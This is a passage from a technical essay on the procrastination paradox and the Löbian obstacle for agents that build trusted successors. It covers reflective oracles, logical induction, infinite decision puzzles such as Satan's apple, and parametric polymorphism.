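Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein also tried to build a logic that could reason about reflective oracles and, through them, about itself. They hoped P could assign positive probability to its own reflection principle. P could then condition on the principle and repeat the process to trust itself further.

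Taylor proved that this can't work. So far, the reflection principle has been a fact about P, stated from outside the logic. Let R be a single sentence inside the logic which states that P is coherent and that the reflection principle holds for every φ, a and b. Let G again be the sentence "P(G) < 1". The following argument gives her result:

1. The first half of the liar argument used only coherence and the reflection principle. Inside the logic, R is enough to repeat it, so R implies that P(G) = 1, and hence that G is false.
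2. If R had positive probability, "G is false" would have positive probability too, and P(G) would be less than 1.
3. But the reflection principle does hold for P, so P(G) is 1.
4. R therefore has probability 0.

So P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle, but it assigns probability 1 to the claim that it lacks at least one of these properties. Taylor adds that P can also assign probability 1 to its own coherence, in which case it assigns probability 1 to the failure of its reflection principle. This is worse than PA's situation under Gödel's second theorem, because PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. The truth theory FS is more like P, because it proves that not all its theorems are true.

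One commenter asked whether a weaker principle allowing a small fixed error might be possible. Someone replied that they remembered Christiano having a proof against the general version for small enough errors, but did not remember its details.

Christiano's logic therefore has enough self-trust to bring back the procrastination paradox, because the button argument applies the reflection principle to one sentence at a time. But the logic doesn't give agents a general reason to trust their successors. A parent that doesn't know which sentences its successor will rely on would naturally appeal to the general principle, to which P assigns probability 0.

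### Doubts that do get the button pressed

Some uncertainty remains however well the agents know one another's reasoning. Suppose the button has a 1 per cent chance of breaking permanently at each handover. Even if the next agent is certain to press if it can, waiting is worth 0.99, while pressing now is worth 1. Every agent therefore presses if it gets the chance, so agent 0 presses immediately.

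Agents can no longer justify believing in a later press just because their successors believe in one too. If every agent waited, the chance of a successful press from one agent onwards would be 0.99 times the chance from the next agent onwards. After 1,000 handovers, the chance that the button still worked would be less than 1 in 20,000, and the only chance of a successful press that satisfies the equation for every agent is 0.

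In the ordinary button problem, any chance of failure has this effect, however small, because waiting can at best tie with pressing. The failure requires complete certainty. This changes if waiting also brings some gain. Take the earlier variant in which an agent gets 0.99 for pressing the button itself, 1 if a later agent presses, and 0 if nobody does:

- If each handover carries a 2 per cent risk, waiting is worth at most 0.98, and agent 0 presses.
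- If the risk is 0.5 per cent, agent 0 may wait for agent 2 to press, since the chance of surviving two handovers is just over 0.99. It won't wait for agent 3, because the chance of surviving three is only about 0.985.
- If the risks are 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent, 0.125 per cent and so on, halving each time, the chance that the button ever breaks is less than 1 per cent. Each agent can then believe that somebody will press later unless the button breaks. Waiting appears to be worth more than 0.99, so they all wait, and nobody presses.

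Doubt therefore does not protect the agents if it shrinks fast enough. This could happen if each successor were more reliable than the last, and greater reliability is one reason to build successors.

Random behaviour by the agents, by contrast, makes an eventual press almost certain. Suppose each agent has at least a 1 per cent chance of pressing the button, regardless of what it has decided. The chance that nobody presses it in the first n steps is then at most 0.99 to the power n, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. An agent that waits because it expects a later press is now right to do so.

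Even a large, constant risk is not enough to make an agent stop waiting if the gain from waiting keeps growing. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a game in which an agent starts with $2 and may stop at any time or toss a coin. Heads multiplies its winnings by a fixed number greater than 2. Tails ends the game, and the agent loses its winnings plus a fee equal to the number of tosses. If heads triples the winnings, the first toss gives an even chance of ending up with $6 or losing $1. That is worth $2.50 on average, compared with $2 for stopping, and each later toss is also worth more on average than stopping. An agent that maximizes expected winnings therefore never stops, and it is almost certain to lose everything. In the button problem, the gain from waiting can't keep growing like this because no outcome is worth more than 1.

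### Learning from the long wait

P's probabilities never change, so agents that use P don't begin to suspect that nobody will ever press, even after a million steps without a press. Suppose instead that a program computes new probabilities at every step, and agent n uses Pn, the probabilities at step n. Suppose also that for each true Π1 statement, the probability Pn assigns to it approaches 1 as n grows.

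Suppose each agent presses unless it assigns a probability of at least 0.99 to "somebody presses at some step". If nobody ever pressed, "nobody ever presses" would be a true Π1 statement, and its probability would approach 1. The probability that somebody presses would then eventually fall below 0.99, and the agent at that step would press, contradicting the assumption. So somebody does press, although we can't say in advance when.

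This ability to learn has a cost, which Will Sawin and Abram Demski discovered at a workshop in July 2013 and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced. They proved that if such probabilities also have some plausible coherence properties, they must approach arbitrarily low values for some short, true Π2 statements. A self-referential sentence shows why. Let S be the sentence

"for every m, there is some n > m for which Pn(S) < 0.01".

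1. Suppose S is false. Then there is some m after which Pn(S) is always at least 0.01.
2. That is a true Π1 statement, because a program can compute each Pn(S). Its probability therefore approaches 1.
3. The statement implies that S is false, so by coherence the probability of S approaches 0. This contradicts line 1, so S is true.
4. The probability of S is therefore below 0.01 again and again. If it approaches a limit, as Sawin and Demski assume, that limit is at most 0.01.

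We could use any other positive number in place of 0.01. The program thus becomes almost certain that a true statement is false.

This tradeoff seems acceptable for the button problem, since the goal is a Σ1 statement and S is an artificial sentence about the program's own probabilities. But S has the same form as "somebody presses the button again and again forever". Anyone who wanted agents to pursue a goal of that form would need some assurance that errors like this one do not affect it, and we can't determine from the theorem which ordinary statements are safe.

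### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them day by day. Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A sequence of probabilities is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

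A logical inductor satisfies an approximate version of the reflection principle, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states as a self-knowledge theorem. If the inductor's probability for a sentence today lies between a and b, at least a small margin from either, then today it also assigns a probability close to 1 to the statement "today's probability for this sentence lies between a and b". The margin and the remaining doubt both shrink to 0 as the days pass. The liar sentence "today's probability for this sentence is below 0.5" causes no contradiction, because its probability converges to 0.5.

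The self-trust theorem extends this to later days. It says roughly that if a logical inductor assumes it will later give φ a probability above p, it should already give φ a probability of at least p on that assumption. To state this exactly, let q be the later probability, and let w be a weight that is 0 when q is at most p, rises steadily as q goes from p to p + δ, and is 1 from there on. Count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then, by today's estimates:

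expected value of (φ × w) ≥ p × expected value of w,

with an error that shrinks to 0 as the days pass.

The gradual weight handles sentences such as "the later probability for this sentence is below p". If the later probability is above p, this sentence is false, so the inequality would fail with a sharp cut-off at p. But a logical inductor's probabilities for such sentences settle close to p, where the weight is close to 0, so both sides of the inequality are nearly 0. Self-trust in Christiano's logic also had an exception for probabilities exactly at the threshold.

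The theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day, because the requirement rules out only unlimited profits. The probabilities may be poor for a long time, provided each trader's profit from them is limited. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their bounds on the speed of improvement are poor, and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The errors matter more in an endless line of successors. Even if they shrink to 0, their sum can be infinite, as with 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... One early attempt to prove that an agent based on a logical inductor would trust its later choices covered only a fixed number of steps. It also assumed a continuous goal, which excludes the ordinary button problem.

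### Whether logical inductors press the button

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of logical inductors in the ordinary button problem, but an agent that uses one might procrastinate. The self-trust theorem gives an approximate version of the trust step, with errors that shrink over time, and the breaking-button example shows that shrinking doubts may not be enough to make an agent press the button.

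We also can't count on a logical inductor to learn that nobody will press the button. Its probability for a true Π1 statement does not approach 1 unless the theory it relies on proves the statement. This is how it avoids Sawin and Demski's result, but it also means that the argument from the long wait does not apply. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for a sequence of programs that never halt, a logical inductor learns to give low probability to their halting by any computable deadline. But it can still expect a program to halt eventually, which is the kind of mistake that keeps agents waiting.

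An early agent might still press the button because its probabilities were too rough to support the argument for waiting. That would achieve the goal, but it would not show that the agents' trust in one another was sound.

Later work has mostly asked whether an agent would choose successors of its own kind. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* gives conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility always would. In particular, the agent must be able to copy the action of any rival design, so that it never needs to become that design to get the same result. It must also trust its later probabilities when it assumes that certain statements are true. The proof requires exact equalities, but logical inductors satisfy the relevant conditions only in the limit. A commenter objected to the trust condition, and the author became less confident of it during the discussion. The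 author was also unsure how such an agent would handle a version of the button problem in which it should wait as long as possible but still press the button eventually.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved a similar theorem for an agent that uses updateless decision theory, which means it evaluates its responses to observations by the beliefs it had at the start. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided it knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to remove this condition by using logical induction. Its argument relies on the agent learning the value of its choices from the rewards it sees, so that its average error shrinks to 0. But an agent waiting for a button press that has no deadline receives no reward that would correct its estimate.

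Even an exact theorem of this kind would not show that any agent presses the button, because agents that wait forever can satisfy the theorem's conclusion by keeping the same design at every step.

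## Infinite choices in which every step favours delay

A commenter on Taylor's post suspected that the procrastination paradox comes from unlimited time rather than from self-trust. Some puzzles in decision theory help test this suspicion, because the people in them face endless choices but don't rely on anyone's proofs. Three of these puzzles closely resemble the button problem, but each goes wrong in a different way.

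### A wine that improves every day

An ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, and asked when we should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the question.

Suppose the owner of the only bottle is immortal. Drinking it on day n is worth 1 − 1/2^n, which is 1/2 on day 1, 3/4 on day 2 and 7/8 on day 3. Never drinking it is worth 0. On each day, the owner can argue like this:

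1. If I drink the wine today, I get 1 − 1/2^n.
2. If I drink it tomorrow, I get 1 − 1/2^(n+1), which is more.
3. So I should wait.

He can repeat the argument every day, so he never drinks the wine and gets 0, less than he would have got on day 1. No policy is best, because drinking on any day is worse than drinking on the next, and never drinking is worst.

Line 3 does not follow from the first two. The value of waiting depends on what the owner will do later, and if he would never drink the wine later, he should drink it today. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, find the same mistake in a harsher puzzle. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. At the end of that day, God offers to add two more days in Heaven if the man first spends another day in Hell, and so on. If he stops after k deals,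 he gets k days in Hell and 2k days in Heaven. But he accepts every deal and stays in Hell forever, because he judges each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

Correcting the mistake doesn't settle what the owner of the wine should do. Suppose he knows, for every later day, whether he would drink the wine if he still had it. He does better to wait if he would drink it on some later day, and to drink it now otherwise. So he drinks on day n exactly when he would not drink on any later day. This is Yablo's list with "he drinks on day n" in place of "sentence n is true", and no pattern of choices satisfies it. Therefore no owner can foresee all his own choices and always take the better option.

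### Satan's apple

In another puzzle from the same paper, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she still gets to eat them, but she is expelled from the Garden. She wants most to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as much of the apple as possible.

Let slice 1 be worth 1/2, slice 2 be worth 1/4, slice 3 be worth 1/8 and so on, so that the whole apple is worth 1. Let expulsion cost 100. Then Eve's payoffs include:

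- no slices: 0
- the first ten slices: 1 − 1/1024, or about 0.999
- the first k slices: 1 − 1/2^k
- every slice: 1 − 100 = −99

Satan advises her to consider one slice at a time:

1. Suppose Eve takes only finitely many of the other slices. If she also takes slice n, she still has finitely many, so she gains 1/2^n and stays in the Garden.
2. Suppose she takes infinitely many of the others. She loses the Garden anyway, so taking slice n again gains her 1/2^n.
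3. So she does better to take slice n, whatever else she takes.

Decision theorists say that taking the slice dominates refusing it. Eve applies this argument to every slice and ends up with −99. No policy is best here either, because Eve can always do better than any finite set of slices by taking one more, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses the Garden.

Unlike the owner of the wine, Eve takes her later choices into account, since Satan's argument holds whatever she chooses later. Even if she correctly predicts that she will take every slice and lose the Garden, the next slice is still worth taking.

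Arntzenius and colleagues find a gap in the argument when Eve has to choose all her slices at once. They compare her choice with choosing an outfit. Suppose a pair of green trousers goes better with everything else in your wardrobe than any other pair. If you have finitely many possible outfits, one of them is at least as good as all the rest, and it must include the green trousers, because otherwise you could improve it by swapping them in. This reasoning depends on there being a best outfit, and Eve has no best set of slices. Adding slice 1 improves any set that lacks it, but this doesn't mean she has to choose a set that contains it. She can choose a large finite set.

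If Eve chooses one slice at a time, whether she should take a slice depends on how that choice affects the later ones. If she is sure that taking slice 1 would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But if her choices don't affect later ones, Satan's argument is correct for every slice. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is then rationally required to take them all.

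To make this easier to believe, they have infinitely many advisers decide for Eve, each in a separate cubicle and responsible for one slice. Adviser 37 cares only about Eve and can't affect what the other advisers do. Whatever the others decide, Eve is better off with slice 37, so he advises her to take it. Every other adviser does the same for their own slice.

He might instead reason that the other advisers are like him, so refusing his slice would be evidence that they will refuse theirs. Under evidential decision theory, this is a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning because they accept causal decision theory, under which only the effects of a choice matter.

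### A pile of money that vanishes

In *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* (1999), Barrett and Arntzenius describe an agent who starts with no money in front of an infinite stack of dollar bills numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each round, he can take either one bill from the top of the stack or a bundle of bills. The bundle contains 4 bills in the first round, 8 in the second, 16 in the third and so on, but if he takes it, he must then return the lowest-numbered bill he holds, which is destroyed.

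The bundle gives him a profit of $3 in the first round and $7 in the second, while the single bill always gives him $1. After ten rounds, an agent who always takes the bundle has $4,082, and one who always takes the single bill has $10.

Now suppose the rounds come faster and faster, so that infinitely many fit into an hour. The agent who always took the bundle returned bill 1 in the first round, bill 2 in the second, and so on. His pile grew in every round, but every bill he received was destroyed in some round, so he has nothing at the end of the hour. The agent who always took the single bill has the whole stack at that point.

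Barrett and Arntzenius conclude that it isn't necessarily rational to take the greatest possible profit on every transaction. Two critics, Pulier and Machina, tried to explain the puzzle away in 2000. In *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002), Barrett and Arntzenius replied that both had misunderstood how the puzzle works and the nature of supertasks, which are infinite series of actions completed in a finite time. The loss depends on the supertask. If the agent took one bundle a day forever, he would eventually return any given bill, but his pile would keep growing and he would never be left with nothing.

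A best policy does exist here, which is always to take the single bill. The step-by-step argument fails because the bundle gives a larger profit in its own round but never leaves the agent with more at the end of the hour. If he takes bundles in infinitely many other rounds, he ends up with nothing whichever he takes in this one. If he takes them in only finitely many, he ends up with the whole stack except for one bill per bundle, so another bundle costs him another bill.

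It would be correct if the rounds were certain to end after some finite number, because the agent would then keep the larger pile. In the original story, he doesn't know how many rounds there will be.

Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a version in which the agent can either accept ten roubles and burn the lowest-numbered one he holds, or do nothing. If he accepts k offers and then stops, he keeps 9k roubles, so accepting one more would always have been better. If he accepts infinitely many, he keeps none. Now that the alternative is to do nothing, there is no longer a best policy.

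### Binding oneself in advance

Eve could avoid losing the Garden if she could irrevocably commit to taking only the first million slices. The owner of the wine could commit to drinking it on day 1,000. A slightly larger number would be better in each case, but both commitments are much better than following the step-by-step argument forever.

The commitment has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with pointing out that tiny independent chances of failure at each slice would defeat it. If Eve has one chance in ten million of taking each later slice despite her commitment, she is almost certain to take infinitely many. Such randomness helps in the button problem, because a single accidental press achieves the goal.

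An ordinary resolution won't help Eve if she can abandon it. After the millionth slice, she will see that one more would make her better off, just as Satan said. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people like Eve suffer because they can't bind themselves, and that this inability is not a failure of rationality.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) examines the general principle behind this defence, which is that if a decision rule leads people to disaster only when they can't bind themselves, the disaster is no objection to the rule. Meacham argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it.

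Newcomb's problem shows how much the principle could excuse. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. People who follow this advice usually get only $1,000. They would have bound themselves to take only the closed box if they could have done so before the prediction. Under the principle, their poor results would not count against causal decision theory, although many of the theory's critics think they are a serious objection.

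The defence is more convincing for the advisers than for Eve. The advisers can't coordinate, but Eve makes every choice herself and accepts the same argument each time. If she rejected it at slice 1, she would probably reject it at slice 2 too, so it is hard to imagine that her present choice neither gives her evidence about the later ones nor affects them.

### Settling for good enough

If there is no best option, we might ask only for one that is good enough, which is called satisficing. An entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an agent who can produce one unit of value now or postpone, then two units or postpone, then three, and so on. An agent who tries to get the most value will postpone every time and produce none. The entry contrasts this agent with one who satisfices by an absolute standard, such as accepting anything worth at least 100 units.

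Aiming to get close to the best possible value doesn't work in that example, because the values have no upper limit. The wine's value never exceeds 1, so an owner who wants to get within 0.001 of that limit can drink it on day 10. Similarly, if Eve wants to get within 0.001 of the value of the whole apple without losing the Garden, she can stop after the first ten slices.

Arntzenius and colleagues draw the same distinction for someone whom God lets choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a life approaches a limit as it gets longer, we can sensibly advise them to ask for a very large number of years. If each extra year is worth as much as the last, any standard for "large enough" is arbitrary. They suggest ranking the choices, so that asking for two years is better than asking for one, without calling any choice rational outright.

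Choosing at random doesn't avoid the arbitrariness. Suppose the wine is worth n on day n, and the owner drinks it on day 2 with probability 1/2, on day 4 with probability 1/4, on day 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, although he is certain to drink the wine on some finite day. But he would do better still if he doubled every waiting time and kept the same probabilities.

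A satisficing rule also has to require the agent to stop. If it only permits drinking a wine that is good enough, it may also permit waiting, and an owner who always waits will never drink the wine. The rule works if it requires him to drink the wine on the first day it meets the standard. He then has to follow the rule even though he knows the wine will be better tomorrow.

### Judging whole plans

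Pollock later argued that we should choose plans, not individual actions. In *Against Optimality*, he gives the example of an agent who has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once would risk damaging the truck's springs, but it might still be better than any other single trip, which would move only one of the metals. If there is time for two trips, it may be best to move each metal separately, but we can see this only by comparing groups of actions.

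He also argued that there is usually no best plan, because we can keep improving plans by adding useful tasks. Suppose it is better for an office robot to deliver a document to office 1 than to office 2. Delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery may be better than only delivering it to office 1, and delivering it to office 1 and then recharging may be better still.

Pollock therefore proposed merging all of an agent's adopted plans into a "master plan" and comparing master plans by expected value. *Thinking about Acting* says that an agent should look for good master plans and improve them as better ones come along, because there may be no best one. *Plans And Decisions* (Pollock, 2005) describes the result as an endless process with no precise target.

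This is reasonable advice for a delivery robot, but it does not get the owner to drink his wine. On day 9, he may plan to drink it on day 10. A plan to drink it on day 11 is better, so he adopts that one, and he can go on improving his plan forever. A penalty of 0.001 for each revision would make him stop revising, because once he plans to drink on day 10 or later, no revision could gain that much. But a fixed penalty would not stop him if the wine kept gaining one unit of value every day.

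Eve has the same difficulty. "Take the first million slices" is a good plan, but when Satan offers her the next slice, a plan that includes it is better. She has to keep to the original plan even though she could improve it.

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that rationality imposes any special requirements on whole sequences of choices. They argue that people face one choice at a time, so a rule about the sequence would give them no motive at any particular choice. Pollock's view offers a possible motive, because he thinks an action can be rational simply by being part of a well-chosen plan. The disagreement is about whether a plan's merits can give Eve a reason to refuse a slice she would be better off taking. If they can, she can keep to the plan for that reason and doesn't need the power to bind herself.

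### Ruling out payoffs that drop at infinity

The value of taking Eve's first k slices approaches 1 as k grows, but the value of taking them all is −99. A more radical response is that no reasonable goal has payoffs that drop like this at infinity.

Such a ban would be effective. Suppose an agent has finitely many options at each step, and that whenever a series of plans agrees with some final plan for longer and longer, the final plan is worth at least as much as the limit of their values. By a standard theorem of topology, a best plan then exists. Satan's argument would also be valid:

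1. Start with any set of slices, and add the missing ones in order.
2. By dominance, each addition makes the set better.
3. The sets agree with "take every slice" for longer and longer.
4. Since the payoff does not drop at infinity, taking every slice is at least as good as the set Eve started with.

Eve's payoffs also make her vulnerable to a money pump, which is a series of trades that each look good to her but together only lose her money. Suppose she starts out planning to take no slices. Adding slice n to her plan gains her 1/2^n, so she pays half of that for permission to add it. After infinitely many trades, she has paid 1/2 in total and plans to take every slice. She would then pay a further fee to return to her original plan of taking none.

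Philosophers often use money pumps to argue that it is irrational to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But Eve's preferences are not circular, since they follow the numerical value of each plan. Either it is also irrational to have payoffs like hers, or a money pump does not prove irrationality when it needs infinitely many trades. Arntzenius and colleagues take the second view of a similar argument about bets. They say that a set of individually attractive bets that together guarantee a loss does not show that an agent is irrational if the set is infinite.

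They regard restrictions on decision theory as a last resort, because a restriction seems ad hoc if it serves only to exclude the puzzles. A ban on drops at infinity would also exclude the undiscounted button goal, which is easy to understand and has a best policy. Discounting removes the drop in many cases, but only if the weights shrink faster than the rewards grow. If a wine doubles in value every day, it is still worth waiting another day to drink it even when each day counts for 10 per cent less than the day before.

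### How the button problem differs

In the button problem, pressing at step 0 earns the full value of 1, so the agent has a best policy that doesn't depend on later agents. Pressing now also weakly dominates waiting, because both are worth 1 if a later agent would press, but waiting is worth 0 if none would. The agents wait only because they have wrongly ruled out the possibility that no later agent would press.

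True beliefs about later agents would get the button pressed. Suppose every agent knows which later agents would press if they found the button unpressed, and always chooses the better option, with ties going either way:

1. Suppose only finitely many agents would press, or none.
2. Then some agent who would wait has only agents who would wait after it.
3. That agent knows that nobody after it would press, so it would press, which contradicts line 2.
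4. So infinitely many agents would press, and the first of them does.

Unlimited time is therefore not enough to produce the procrastination paradox. Eve can correctly foresee everything and still take every slice. The owner of the wine, however, cannot both have a complete set of true beliefs about his own choices and always take the better option.

Small changes to the button problem bring it closer to these puzzles. In the earlier variant where an agent values a later press slightly more than its own, an agent with true beliefs would press if and only if no later agent would. This leads to the same contradiction as in the wine problem.

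Arntzenius and colleagues describe another problem similar to the button problem, in which Fred must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he can correctly regard every answer as unimportant, say "0" each time, and lose. The goal of pressing a button infinitely often has the same structure, so an agent with true beliefs about its successors can still fail to achieve it. Fred would win if he always said "1" when his answer made no difference. Arntzenius and colleagues say that he is irrational only if he could have formed an intention to keep saying "1" but did not.

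The defence of Eve doesn't apply to the original button agents, who can achieve their goal without binding anyone. They could also bind their successors, since they choose the successors' code. Agent 0 could build an agent 1 that presses the button no matter what it proves, and then safely wait. The countdown of theories similarly limits the number of handovers in advance. But a parent that fixes its successor's action loses the benefit of the successor's judgement, which is often the reason for building a successor.

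Satisficing doesn't help, because the agent in Fallenstein and Soares's framework is already a kind of satisficer. It accepts any action it believes is at least as good as its fallback, and it believes that waiting meets this standard. Lowering the standard would make waiting easier to justify. A rule requiring the agent to press as soon as pressing was good enough would work, but only by changing what the agent does when waiting is also good enough.

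Judging whole policies is more promising. Agents that all run the same program can compare always pressing, worth 1, with always waiting, worth 0, and do not have to consider whether to leave the job to a successor.

But the comparison is only as reliable as the theory the agent uses to make it. In the guarded descending sequence, T0 falsely proves that some agent presses under the policy that kept all the agents waiting, so an agent using T0 would rate that policy as highly as pressing at step 0.

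## What each way round the Löbian obstacle gives up

The schemes in the earlier sections fail in different places, but together they suggest a conjecture. If a line of proof-based agents never ends and every agent can vouch for the next, the agents must give up at least one of these:

- soundness, meaning that everything they prove is true of the ordinary numbers
- full trust, meaning that an agent can go from "my successor will have proved that its action achieves the goal" to "the goal will be achieved", whatever the goal is
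- open-ended goals, such as the button goal, which set no deadline

Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox as two sides of one coin, but they don't claim that every scheme must run into one or the other. In 2014 they still hoped for a satisfactory solution.

### Which part is a theorem

If we take the three conditions literally, the button problem proves the conjecture. Agents with full trust can all prove that a later agent will press the button, so they may all wait. If they do, nobody presses it, so their conclusions are false and the agents are not sound.

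The argument needs an endless sequence of agents, each of which accepts any valid proof and can describe the rule for choosing successors. A program that picks the successors provides such a rule. The Procrastination Theorem goes further, showing that the theories it covers are unsound even if the agents never get a button.

The proof uses full trust only for the button goal, so restricting trust helps only if it limits trust for that goal. The sound series built with θ is not an exception, even though its theories trust one another about Σ1 statements. Infinitely many of its agents run out of time before they can use their trust axioms, and in the button problem those agents press the button.

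It is still a conjecture that no other kind of trust avoids the choice. An agent might avoid it by trusting a successor for some special reason, by trusting it only after changing the conclusion of the successor's proof, or by not relying on proofs at all.

### A ladder with seven rungs

The simplest repair, the countdown described earlier, gives up the endless line of successors. T0 is ZFC, and an agent using any later theory trusts the theory before it.

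To show that the theories are consistent, Fallenstein and Soares assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so large that the sets formed before reaching it are themselves a model of ZFC. The whole numbers in this model are the ordinary ones, so one model works for the entire ladder:

1. Everything ZFC proves holds in the model. The axioms that T1 adds say only that ZFC's theorems hold, so they hold in the model too.
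2. T1 therefore holds in the model, and so does everything it proves. This makes the new axioms of T2 hold.
3. The same step works for T3, T4 and so on.

An agent that starts with T7 reaches a successor with T0 after seven rewrites. The T0 agent can still act on direct proofs and approve a successor whose behaviour it can work out completely, but it can't use the general argument.

Seven handovers is very few, because in this framework leaving the code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor. An agent that made one decision per second would use them up in seven seconds. But the designer can start with a much higher theory, such as the one numbered 10^100. It follows the same pattern as T7, and storing its number takes only about a hundred digits. An agent that started there could make a billion handovers per second for more than 10^80 years.

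So the limit on handovers need not matter in practice. But in such a long sequence of agents, every agent except the last may leave the button for its successor to press, and the world may end before the last agent can press it.

Numbering the theories with infinite ordinals would let the designer leave the number of handovers open, but every descent would still end, as it does with Pakhomov and Walsh's ranks. Nate Soares notes in the comments on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* that such a chain can be arbitrarily long but never infinite. Choosing successors along a well-founded order, as the commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* proposed, would have the same limit.

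### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism keeps the endless line of agents and lets them all use the same theory. The name comes from programming, where it describes code that works unchanged for many types of data. Similarly, the theory works for many values of a number.

Add to PA a constant κ, which names some whole number without saying which. The theory Tκ has, for every formula φ, the axiom

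if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

So Tκ trusts its own theorems with κ replaced by κ − 1. If κ is above 0 and Tκ proves that a bridge will stand for κ years, Tκ may conclude that it will stand for κ − 1 years.

This is sound whichever number κ names:

1. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails.
2. If κ is 1, they say that whatever Tκ proves about κ is true of 0. By line 1, all the axioms are true when κ is 0, so the theorems are too.
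3. The case of 1 settles the case of 2 in the same way, and so on.

Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because Tκ can't prove the ordinary soundness schema. To do that, it would have to prove κ > 0, which it can't because its axioms are also true when κ is 0.

The agents' goal has to mention κ. Suppose it is "the world is safe for the next κ steps", and suppose each agent has a safe fallback, which it replaces only with an action that Tκ proves will meet the goal. A parent can then approve a successor of exactly its own kind:

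1. If κ is 0, the goal covers no steps, so there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is above 0, the parent checks directly that building the successor is safe for one step.
3. The successor departs from its fallback only with a proof in Tκ that the world will be safe for κ steps from then on. By the trust axiom, the world will be safe for κ − 1 steps.
4. One step and κ − 1 further steps make κ steps.

The successor can repeat this proof for its own successor, with the same theory and the same goal, so the chain of successors can continue indefinitely. The subtraction is harmless because one of the κ steps has already passed by the time the successor acts.

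Soares explains that an agent with this goal thinks its successors might become inconsistent after step κ, and doesn't mind because it doesn't care about the world after that. Any plan with a valid proof is still safe forever, because Tκ proves only statements that are true for every value of κ. If a plan would destroy the world at step 50, for example, then "the plan keeps the world safe for κ steps" is false when κ is 50, so the verifier would never accept a proof for this plan. The agent itself can't conclude that such plans are safe forever, because logic lets us generalise from a constant only if no axiom mentions it, and Tκ has axioms that mention κ.

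For statements that don't mention κ, the scheme works like the ladder. If we add the axiom κ > 8 to Tκ, the resulting theory fully trusts Tκ plus κ > 7 about such statements, but doesn't fully trust itself. An agent that needs this kind of trust uses up a rung at each handover.

### The button within κ steps

In the button problem, the goal becomes "somebody presses within the next κ steps". To wait, an agent would need a proof in Tκ that one of its successors will press in that time. That claim is false if κ is 0, because no successor has time to press, so Tκ doesn't prove it and agent 0 presses the button.

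Going back to the undated goal does not change the result. The argument for waiting is now valid only if κ is above 0, and no other proof can exist, for the same reason as with ZFC.

Like plain ZFC, parametric polymorphism thus passes the test by preventing the agent from leaving the job to somebody else. The two kinds of goal differ at κ = 0, because a guarantee that no harm will occur in the next zero steps is automatically true, while a guarantee that somebody will finish a job in that time is automatically false.

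Soares mentions stronger versions that use infinite ordinals and can express goals such as doing something eventually, with the deadline chosen later. He adds that some goals remain hard to express, and he links this difficulty to the procrastination paradox.

### An oracle that always says yes

Vanessa Kosoy, whose post Soares was commenting on, wanted to use κ without building a time limit into the goal. An agent that compares expected utilities has to prove useful bounds on them, and it can't do that if the utility depends only on what happens before an unknown step κ.

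In her variant, the agent can query a black box about whether κ > 1, κ > 2, and so on. Once the box has confirmed that κ > n, the agent may act on a proof of "if κ > n, this action achieves the goal". The box always returns yes, although the agent is sure that the true answer is no for some n.

Soares replied that if the box could be replaced by a formula whose instances are each provable but whose generalisation is not, Kosoy had reinvented the guarded descending sequence. He then asked her to walk through the button problem, with a perfect copy as the successor and pressing as the fallback. Kosoy agreed that her agents fail it. Like the agents in the guarded sequence, they expect the line of successors to reach a point where trust ends and an agent presses the button, but the line never reaches that point.

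She doesn't consider this a severe problem. The variant works for any safety goal. More generally, she would require the utility function to be semicontinuous, which here means ruling out the drops at infinity in Eve's payoffs. Unlike the guarded sequence, her scheme doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of unprovable formula.

Kosoy also tried to let the agents know that their line is endless, by having κ name an infinite ordinal. She later found that this version was wrong, because the trust axiom has to subtract one from κ, and some infinite ordinals, such as ω, have no ordinal immediately before them.

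### Beliefs that make themselves true

Agents that all use PA can sometimes rely on one another without any trust axioms. Suppose each agent in an endless line can continue, quit or explode. Quitting ends the game with 0 and exploding ends it with −10. Continuing at step n earns 1/2^n and passes the game to the next agent. The best outcome is for every agent to continue, which earns a total of 2 starting from step 0.

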